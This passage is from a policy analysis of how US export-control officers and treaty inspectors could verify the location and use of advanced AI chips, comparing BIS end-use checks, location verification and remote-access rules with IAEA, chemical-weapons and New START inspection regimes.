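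An officer would need some training and equipment to inspect a running server, and GAO found in 2004 that most of the agents it surveyed had no training in electronics. BIS can fix that with money. It needs no new right of access, because an officer already in the room can ask to see a server running, and a refusal gives BIS a reason to withhold a favorable rating.

### Does it stay where the officer saw it?

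If an officer had visited the Southeast Asian company in early April 2025 and found real servers, a favorable rating would have been correct that day but out of date by mid-May. BIS would have to return every few weeks to notice a move that fast through visits alone. At the 2025 pace of about 135 checks a year, one officer could visit only about 11 sites a month, with no time left for anything else.

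A visit also proves more when the servers are racked, connected to power and cooling, and serving paying customers, because they are then more expensive to move than servers in boxes. Prosecutors say the Super Micro replicas stood in rented warehouses. Even real AI servers in a warehouse should worry an inspector, because the chips lose value every month and a genuine buyer would usually want to be running them.

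Chips can also pass through several countries quickly. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people with illegally exporting AI servers. Of the 74 servers that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went to Japan, then Hong Kong, then the mainland, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). An officer in any of those places would have had very little time to find them.

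### Who is using the chips?

Even if every chip in a Malaysian data center is genuine and never leaves, a company in Hangzhou could rent 2,000 of them over the internet, train a model for three months and download it. The chips would still be where the license requires, and an officer who inspected them would find nothing wrong. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a 2025 article against tracking legislation, uses a similar example. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers in the region, or it might be part of a training cluster that an intermediary with ties to China controls.

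According to Avellar and Grunewald, the EAR still did not regulate cloud access directly in July 2026, though BIS could attach conditions to a chip license and already controlled some help with training models for weapons or military intelligence. BIS's remote-access rule changed this when it took effect on November 19, 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) sets out the rule's main terms, and Morrison Foerster explains several details.

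The license requirement applies to anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data center will use them to supply "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers supply to companies based in other embargoed countries or in Macau, and to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), a score based on a chip's peak speed. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each, would reach the threshold. BIS adds together the computing power of data centers that are networked to share work as a single unit.

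The rule also covers data centers that change their customers later. If a data center bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and then starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese developer, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one after that date "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

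BIS also threatened consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. These threats put pressure on governments directly, while the Unverified List does so only through their companies. The threats may matter more to Malaysia or Thailand, which want data centers, than to China, which already faces most of the restrictions.

### How BIS could check the remote-access rule

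An officer would need to establish how much computing power the data center gives each customer and who ultimately owns those customers, and could not do either by counting chips.

Checking who owns a customer mostly requires access to company registers, which can be searched as easily from Washington as from the site. BIS requires data centers to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies collect the names of parent firms, major shareholders and directors, and run them through commercial screening software. They rate these enhanced checks as moderately effective, because a sophisticated buyer can hide behind layers of companies and the software depends on the quality of its data. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as low in effectiveness, because a front company can choose a line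 of business that needs many chips.

A data center cannot avoid the rule by refusing to ask questions. BIS has long told exporters that they must inquire when they see a warning sign and must not deliberately keep themselves ignorant. But BIS would have to show what the operator knew, and a photograph of a server room does not help with that. Emails, contracts and invoices are much better evidence.

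For the amount of computing power, Avellar and Grunewald propose what they call a compute provisioning audit. The data center would go through its allocation logs and bills and calculate for each customer:

computation = peak speed of one chip × utilization × time × number of chips

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. A customer running 760 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) performs about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. If the data center can't measure utilization and assumes 40 percent when the true figure is 80 percent, it reports half the real amount.

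Avellar and Grunewald designed the audit for a possible limit on the total computation a customer receives over months, but BIS's November rule limits how much capacity customers can use at any one time. An auditor could test the new rule with the same logs and a slightly different calculation, looking for the largest number of chips assigned to covered customers at once. This would be easier because the auditor could ignore utilization.

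Even with good logs, a Chinese developer could rent 500 chips from each of several unconnected companies without any single audit showing a breach. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a system for cloud companies to share information, like the one banks use against fraud. But they propose reports only twice a year, which may be too infrequent to catch a three-month training run.

The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to check. If a data center operator says that its Chinese customer is an online shop using the chips to choose which products to display, that claim could be false even if the customer list and chip count are accurate. To test it, an officer would have to find out what the chips are computing. Monitors of an AI treaty would face the same problem.

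The license requirement may help BIS before anyone makes a visit. By February 2027, data centers that want to keep large Chinese customers should have applied, and BIS will have a list of sites to inspect and a description of what each one claims to do. Operators that intend to cheat will not be on the list, but an operator found to have such a customer without having applied will find it harder to claim it misunderstood the rule.

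### Remedies and their ratings

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods that BIS could start using within about a year. The table gives their ratings for the seven most relevant to the problems above.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Slow and costly, and a company can stage it |
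| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Video walkthrough that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of chips and trained staff at US posts |
| Location checks from signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive | No information until the chips are running on a network |
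| Audits of customer checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive | Exporters may not report the customers that matter |
| Compute provisioning audits | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers can split work among providers |

A "high" rating means that state-backed buyers, firms that use shell companies and professional smugglers would all find a method hard to evade. Avellar and Grunewald say they based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests. The "high" for on-site inspection seems generous given the Super Micro case, which they also discuss. It makes sense only if inspectors take the precautions they recommend, and BIS has not said that its officers routinely do.

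### Private auditors

BIS has a few dozen enforcement officials abroad at most, so Avellar and Grunewald want accredited private auditors to do much of the checking. BIS would approve the firms and set the format of their reports, and exporters or data centers would call them in. No such accreditation system exists yet.

Private auditors have an advantage over BIS officers besides their number, because a seller can write their access into the contract. The buyer agrees in advance to admit an auditor, perhaps at short notice, and if it refuses, it breaks the contract and the seller can stop supplying it. This is the nearest thing to an inspection right that the United States could create without a treaty. It binds the company, but the host government can still object. In mainland China, MOFCOM claimed a say in 2007 over visits that companies had already accepted, so it might well regard a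 BIS-accredited auditor as working for BIS.

Auditors may want to please whoever pays them. Sellers already carry out their own checks, with mixed results. According to a document from Taiwanese prosecutors cited by AP, Nvidia's sales of more than eight high-end servers require company staff to check the client on site. The nine people charged included two people from Super Micro and an Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors described as the "key figure" in authorizing the release of the chips. The charges are unproven, but if prosecutors are right, some of the people responsible for stopping the sale wanted it to go through.

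An independent auditor should do better than a sales department, particularly if BIS assigned the auditor and sent its own officers to repeat some of the visits. Avellar and Grunewald only outline the system, referring to a separate report on accreditation, and do not say what it would cost.

### Video inspections and return requests

Auditors can inspect a data center by video, which is cheaper than traveling there. The data center can install fixed cameras for the auditor to watch, each in view of another so that nobody can tamper with one unseen. United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras in a similar way at missile-engine test stands. Alternatively, an employee can walk through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. Avellar and Grunewald worry most that AI-generated video could replace the real picture during transmission. They recommend that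 auditors control the connection and ask staff to do unexpected things, such as opening a particular rack. It is also hard to tell a working server from a replica on camera, so the auditor would still need identification from the chips themselves.

With a return request, BIS would pick chips at random from a central register and tell the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would check the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. Owners already take chips out of servers when they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year.

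The odds work as they do for random visits, but each chip sampled requires a parcel instead of a trip. The deadline is the weak point because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours. A smuggler with good contacts might get a chip back within 48 hours, though doing this repeatedly through customs would be risky. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring a well-known courier so that the parcel's origin can be traced. They would start in places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognize a chip with a false identity.

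*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is less favorable to both methods. It rates location checks over a network as more robust than video or mail-in inspections, and concludes that the best system would combine them with physical inspections.

### Location checks from signal delay

A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to a chip. The chip signs its reply with its own key, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that comes back after 5 milliseconds must have come from within 500 kilometers. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometers away. With several landmarks, regulators can narrow the area further. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*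 argued in 2024 that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. It is precise enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen but works less well close to a border.

A slow reply proves little, because a compliant data center may have a poor connection. A fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the landmark, provided that the chip's key is still secret and the landmark can be trusted. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could distort the timings with unusual network routes or faster links, or take control of a landmark. They recommend more landmarks near high-risk places and a register of where each chip should be.

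The on-chip software would cost an estimated $1 million or less to develop, and the landmarks would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. At roughly $5,000 a visit, the higher figure would pay for 2,500 end-use checks a year, but the landmarks could query every connected chip around the clock. Chips in transit or in storage can't reply, so in the Super Micro case the landmarks would have received no replies from the missing servers. A buyer might be able to explain a few weeks without replies, but it would struggle to explain why $2.5 billion of servers had never gone online. An officer should visit at that point.

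CSET was more cautious. Its researchers found that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also found that people had paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the landmarks, while CSET recommends a trusted third party with BIS certification, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's arrangement seems better, since a manufacturer profits from the sales that a bad result would stop. A foreign government would also have more reason to believe a third party than Nvidia or BIS.

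Neither group thinks location checks reveal what a chip is computing or for whom. Such checks would not stop the Hangzhou company from renting chips in Malaysia.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have tested a simple version on Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the technology, starting with its Blackwell chips. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that "neocloud" customers outside the United States, firms that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. How much this adds will depend on whether it reaches firms that buy through resellers, where smuggling is easiest to hide.

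The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But the company's decision two weeks later to require its own tracking software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

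The March version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported or change hands abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including location signals and "periodic on-site audits". In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for the auditors. Rehman also thinks a year is too long. The objection about surprise is a good one, and the Super Micro case supports it, though the department could require random audits under the same wording.

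In July 2026 lawmakers added the act and two other export control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the negotiators needed. As of December 5 the act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

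## What can treaty inspectors demand that export control officers cannot?

Treaty inspectors have a written right of entry. Better tracking software would give BIS more information about chips abroad, but it would not oblige any government to let an officer in. Three inspection regimes show how the right of entry works and what happened to it when a state wanted the inspectors gone.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies "safeguards", a system of accounting and inspection, to nuclear material in states that have renounced nuclear weapons. These states can also adopt an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects for compliance. New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to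 February 2026, and each country inspected the other.

| | End-use checks | IAEA safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | None; the company must agree and the host government must not object | The state's safeguards agreement | The convention | The treaty, for each side on the other's territory |
| What the state declares | Nothing; BIS has exporters' filings | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and the design of each facility | Chemical weapons and related plants, plus industrial plants that handle listed chemicals | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers |
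| Notice | No fixed period | 24 hours or a week for most routine visits; 24 or two hours under the Additional Protocol | 12 hours for a challenge inspection; two to five days for most industrial plants | 32 hours |
| Visits per year | 1,840 worldwide in fiscal 2025, none guaranteed | Limits that depend on the type of facility | At most two for most industrial sites; no set limit on challenge inspections | 18 for each side |
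| Undeclared sites | An officer can ask | Yes under the Additional Protocol; otherwise only with the state's agreement | Yes, by challenge inspection | No; each side relied on satellites |
| Protection of secrets | No published rules agreed with the host | The agency must keep what it learns confidential | The state may shield anything unrelated to the convention | The host could put covers over warheads |
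| Inspectors' immunity | Depends on their embassy or consular status | Enough to do their work | Similar to a diplomat's | Similar to a diplomat's |
| After a refusal | An "unverified" rating and perhaps a listing for the company | The agency's board can find a breach and report it to the UN Security Council | The members' council can refer the case to a conference of all parties | Talks in a joint commission, then countermeasures or withdrawal |

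### The right to enter

The template for the standard nuclear agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), gives the agency "the right to make inspections". The state consents once, when it concludes the agreement, and after that the agency gives notice of its visits instead of asking permission. The state can still reject individual inspectors, although repeated rejections go to the Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee the agency. It can also send escorts, provided they don't delay the inspectors.

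On a routine visit, inspectors may see only the accounting records and the "strategic points" that the state and the agency agreed on in advance. If the agency needs more, it can call for a special inspection, but the template allows the extra access only "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, the board can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay.

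The Additional Protocol goes further by letting the IAEA ask to see any location it specifies, on 24 hours' notice, to make sure the state's declaration is correct and complete (Congressional Research Service, *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*). If inspectors are already at a nuclear site, two hours' notice is enough for another building there (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2021).

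BIS acts for the host country when the IAEA wants this kind of access to a location in the United States. The IAEA must notify the US government at least 24 hours ahead, and under the *Code of Federal Regulations*, BIS must pass the notice to the owner in writing. BIS can also send an advance team to help the site prepare and identify sensitive technology.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most ambitious right of entry. Under Article IX, any party can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another party's territory, and the accused state must permit it. The organisation's director-general forwards the request to that state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.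 The accusing and accused states may not vote.

Thirty-one governments would have to act within 12 hours to stop a challenge inspection, whereas China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) can stop an end-use check by not answering. Access can take much longer, though, because the convention's Verification Annex gives the state up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country to let it inside the site. During that time the state must record the vehicles that leave. Someone hiding a rack of AI servers would have more than four days to move it, but would have to get it past the gate unnoticed.

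### Notice and numbers

Under the standard nuclear agreement, the agency gives 24 hours' notice of a routine visit to plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice in most other cases. It may also make some routine visits unannounced, chosen at random. Such visits would make it much harder to stage replica servers, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

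The agreement also limits routine inspections. A state's yearly allowance includes 50 inspector-days for each reactor or sealed store. The ceiling for each plant that works with plutonium or more highly enriched uranium is at least 450 inspector-days, so inspectors can spend the most time on the material closest to a weapon. Small facilities get at most one routine visit a year.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, American inspectors had 35 Russian sites to cover. The earlier START I allowed 28 inspections a year for 70 sites in four countries. If inspectors never visited a site twice in the same year, they could see about half of the sites annually under New START, compared with 40 percent under START I. The center also quotes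 an American admiral as saying there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility" as before, which is true only if each New START visit to a deployed base counts as two, because it combined two kinds of START I inspection.

BIS can't calculate a similar percentage because it has no list of sites.

### Secrets and immunity

Confidentiality rules make it easier for a state to accept foreign inspectors. The IAEA may not publish what its inspectors learn or pass it to any state, except for specific information that its board needs. If the state asks, the IAEA must examine especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. The state can also have inspectors treat a commercially sensitive process step as a closed box, measuring what goes in and comes out. In a challenge inspection, the inspected state may protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to chemical weapons,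 but it must still make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it is complying.

An end-use check sends information straight to the government that is trying to limit the buyer's access to technology. The operator of a Chinese data center therefore has more reason to worry about showing its customer list to a BIS officer than to an international inspector bound by confidentiality rules. BIS could infer less from a refusal than the inspector could, since an honest company could have the same worry.

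Inspectors need immunity because a host government could otherwise arrest them for collecting evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention and New START gave inspectors protections similar to a diplomat's, and the standard nuclear safeguards agreement requires enough immunity for inspectors to do their work. An export control officer may have immunity through an embassy or consular post, but no treaty protects the visit itself.

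### What a declaration adds

A state that signs the standard nuclear agreement must send the IAEA an initial report on all the material the agreement covers. After that it must report changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they happen. The agency keeps a single inventory of the material "irrespective of its origin". It can then work out what should be at a site and compare the result with what inspectors find:

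opening stock + receipts − shipments − counted stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a data center company declares 5,000 AI chips at the start of the year, buys 1,000 and sells 300. Inspectors should find 5,700 chips. If they count 5,500, 200 are missing and the company has to explain why. A BIS officer at the same site who had only export filings could not tell whether a gap of 200 was suspicious. The calculation would also be simpler than it is for uranium, because inspectors can count chips exactly and would not have to allow for measurement error. A treaty inventory could also include chips that the EAR do not cover.

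The other two regimes also require states to report what they hold. New START required both sides to maintain an extensive database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, which inspections then confirmed (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2016). Each missile and heavy bomber had its own number, much like a chip's serial number. Under the chemical convention, states must declare any chemical weapons or related facilities they have had since 1946, as well as industrial facilities that handle listed chemicals above set amounts (India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Fundamental Provisions*).

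Declarations have gaps. The standard nuclear agreement does not cover uranium in mines or ore processing. It also lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for non-explosive military use, such as submarine fuel, if it informs the agency and promises not to make weapons with the material. The largest weakness is that the state writes the declaration itself, so a state that intends to cheat will leave things out.

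### Iraq before 1991

In the 1980s, the IAEA's yearly inspections missed almost all of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, which international teams uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

The inspectors had followed the rules, going to agreed points in declared buildings and comparing the material there with Iraq's records. The agreement also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency needed a reason to request one and Iraq's consent to the access. Checking an inventory can reveal that material is missing from a declared plant, but not that an undeclared plant exists.

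The IAEA's members adopted the model Additional Protocol in 1997 in response. It requires states to declare much more, covering all parts of their nuclear fuel cycle, and gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a protocol.

Signing the IAEA's Additional Protocol is voluntary, so the states the agency most wants to inspect can decline. Iran signed in 2003 but never brought the protocol into force. It applied the terms provisionally until 2006 and again later, but stopped in February 2021. The IAEA has not been able to use the protocol's access rights there since.

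An end-use check has a small advantage over a routine IAEA visit because BIS officers don't work from the host government's declaration. They can follow a shipping record or a tip to an address the government would prefer not to disclose, as long as someone lets them in.

### The unused challenge inspection

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, despite serious accusations in that time, most prominently against Syria.

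On April 14, 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched airstrikes in Syria, a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that the three governments should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their reasons for choosing one of the targets. An inspection might have revealed more about the sites, but it would not have punished anyone for the attack, and punishment was at least part of what the governments wanted.

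Article IX gives states several reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to hand over the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal intelligence sources. Parties should first try to settle doubts by consultation whenever possible, which a reluctant government can cite as a reason to wait. If the Executive Council decides that a request was an abuse, it must consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. An inspection that found nothing would also help clear the accused state, even if that state had moved the evidence beforehand.

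Some officials and analysts warned years ago that the right would lose its credibility and deterrent effect if nobody used it. Its supporters can reply that a state deciding whether to build a secret plant still has to consider a possible inspection, though it is very hard to tell whether that has stopped anyone. BIS makes well over a thousand checks a year, so it at least knows which parts of its system fail in practice.

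Routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention have a better record. The convention puts every place where a state stores or destroys chemical weapons under systematic verification, with inspectors and instruments on site. The states that declared stockpiles have destroyed them under this supervision. The convention's procedure for weapons that governments deny having remains untested.

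### The end of New START inspections

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally but temporarily barred American inspectors from its sites, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it too hard for its own inspectors to work in the United States. The United States denied this and reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty. President Putin suspended Russia's participation the next month. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notifications, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

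Inspectors worked for about nine of New START's 15 years. During that time, the United States and Russia counted warheads at each other's bases on 32 hours' notice. BIS has never had anything close to that access in China. But inspectors could enter only as long as both governments wanted the inspections.

BIS's access in Russia also collapsed as US-Russian relations broke down, but under New START Washington could cite a specific violation and lawfully stop giving Moscow information in response.

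### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran is the clearest example of how much a treaty right can achieve when a state resists. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and sites, and declared it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

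The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) records that Director General Grossi and Iran's foreign minister met in Cairo in September 2025 and agreed on procedures for new inspections. On November 20, the day the agency's board passed another resolution on Iran, Tehran declared the agreement terminated. In February 2026 it told the agency that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and the agency stopped its work for a second time.

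IAEA inspectors returned in the first days of June 2026, but only to Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant, which accounts for three of the country's 22 declared facilities. Ten others had also escaped damage in the June 2025 strikes, but the agency had no access to them in the months covered by its report. In mid-November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that Bushehr was still the only place inspectors had visited in the last quarter.

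Iran argues that the attacks caused the loss of access. A foreign ministry spokesman blamed the alleged non-compliance on American and Israeli strikes (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

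The argument has some force, since inspectors left because of the bombing and few governments would welcome visitors who might confirm to an enemy what its bombs had missed. But the board had found Iran in non-compliance before the first strike, over conduct going back six years. The attacks also don't explain why Iran shut inspectors out of undamaged sites, although a continuing war makes any visit riskier. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States pointed out that the agency saw no technical or safety reason to stay away from the damaged sites. This was unlikely to reassure Tehran, because the United States had bombed some of those sites itself.

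The agency has lost sight of Iran's enriched uranium, but it estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of the 60 percent material. Grossi has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them. BIS has no comparable figure for American AI chips smuggled into China, because nobody declared them.

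The agency's knowledge has a large gap, however. On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of its most enriched uranium. In February 2026 the agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused.

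### When a refusal is a breach

In June 2026, the IAEA's board passed a resolution by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions, noting that the agency could draw no conclusion about Iran's declared material (IAEA, 2026). On September 9, it voted 23 to three to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight governments abstained. This was the first such report in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).

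The votes have not reopened the damaged sites, and Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts that after the previous report, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then passed a series of sanctions. The procedure was the same both times, but in 2006 Russia and China did not block action. After the September vote, Iranian officials offered to resume inspections as part of a broader diplomatic agreement, so Tehran is now using access to its sites to bargain.

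BIS did better with China in 2022, when Chinese officials began admitting its officers within weeks of the Entity List threat, whereas the IAEA board waited 15 months between finding Iran in breach and reporting it. The comparison overstates BIS's advantage, because China was mostly deciding whether officers could see goods at ordinary manufacturers and laboratories, while Iran was at war over the things inspectors wanted to see. Even so, a trade penalty that one government can impose quickly may get inspectors access when a treaty organization can't.

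The treaty gives other governments much more information than end-use checks do. Iran's obligations are public, and the IAEA has published the dates of its requests and a summary of Iran's answers. Any government can read the record and judge Iran's excuses, some of which are good. When MOFCOM left BIS without a check for over two years, other governments had only the word of American officials. The terms of the 2004 understanding are classified, so outsiders could not tell whether China had broken a promise.

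When a state violates a treaty by refusing to admit inspectors, other parties can protect themselves before they know what it is hiding. The United States stopped sending Russia its nuclear data without having to prove that Russia had exceeded the warhead limit, because Russia's refusal to admit inspectors was itself a violation. If China postpones an end-use check, the United States can restrict exports, but China has broken no published commitment and other countries have no agreed reason to join in.

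The Security Council would be a poor enforcer of an AI agreement, because the United States and China, whose compliance would matter most, both hold vetoes. New START is a closer model for them. It had no outside enforcer, and each side's main protection was that it could stop sending data and close its own sites if the other did so first.

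## How much of an AI agreement could end-use checks verify?

An agreement that banned most large-scale AI training would need much closer inspection than one that only required companies to test their biggest models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of the stricter kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, as a threat to human survival.

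Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, published in November 2025, is one demanding proposal among several. They write that the political will for it does not exist yet and that many of its numbers are guesses. Still, the numbers make it possible to work out what an export control officer could and could not verify under it.

### The draft treaty's rules

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The draft measures training in operations, the calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no permission. The ban would have covered some leading models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

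Governments would have to declare every site with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have 120 days to find these chips, gather them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, quantities and serial numbers. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

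The parties would accept continuous verification at the declared sites. The methods listed in the draft include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips are computing, and the technical body could rerun some of the work to check the declaration.

If the technical body decides that its methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, the owner has to switch them off, and inspectors verify that they stay off. By contrast, when BIS can't complete a check, the chips keep running, though the company may have trouble buying more.

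Continuous verification sounds excessive until one works out how long a forbidden run takes. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 can sustain about 10^15 operations per second in training, so:

time to reach the ban = 10^24 ÷ (number of chips × 10^15 per second)

The table applies this to sites of different sizes and includes Scher and colleagues' estimates of how easily governments could find them. It leaves out the efficiency that large clusters lose in practice.

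| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Yes, it is hard to hide |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | About 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

An officer could inspect a site with 10,000 chips on Monday and leave satisfied, and the operator could still finish a forbidden run by Wednesday.

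### A milder design

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that apply only to projects using thousands of chips for several months, so a company with 200 chips would be exempt. Such a rule might require developers to test a frontier model for its usefulness in making weapons of mass destruction before deploying it widely.

Under this design, states need to verify that declared projects are what their owners say they are, that known data centers have no spare capacity for undeclared projects, and that nobody has a large hidden collection of chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of evidence:

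- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three layers that rely on people could start operating with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

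*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier survey for the same institute as the draft treaty, also found that most verification methods need years of research. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about physical access, because inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras right away if governments let them in. Export control officers already know how to visit sites and count items, which would help anyone who wants to build on end-use checks.

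### Where the chips are

An end-use check is most useful for verifying where chips are, because an officer can confirm that a given number of real chips were at an address on a given day. Treaty inspectors would do much the same on their first visit.

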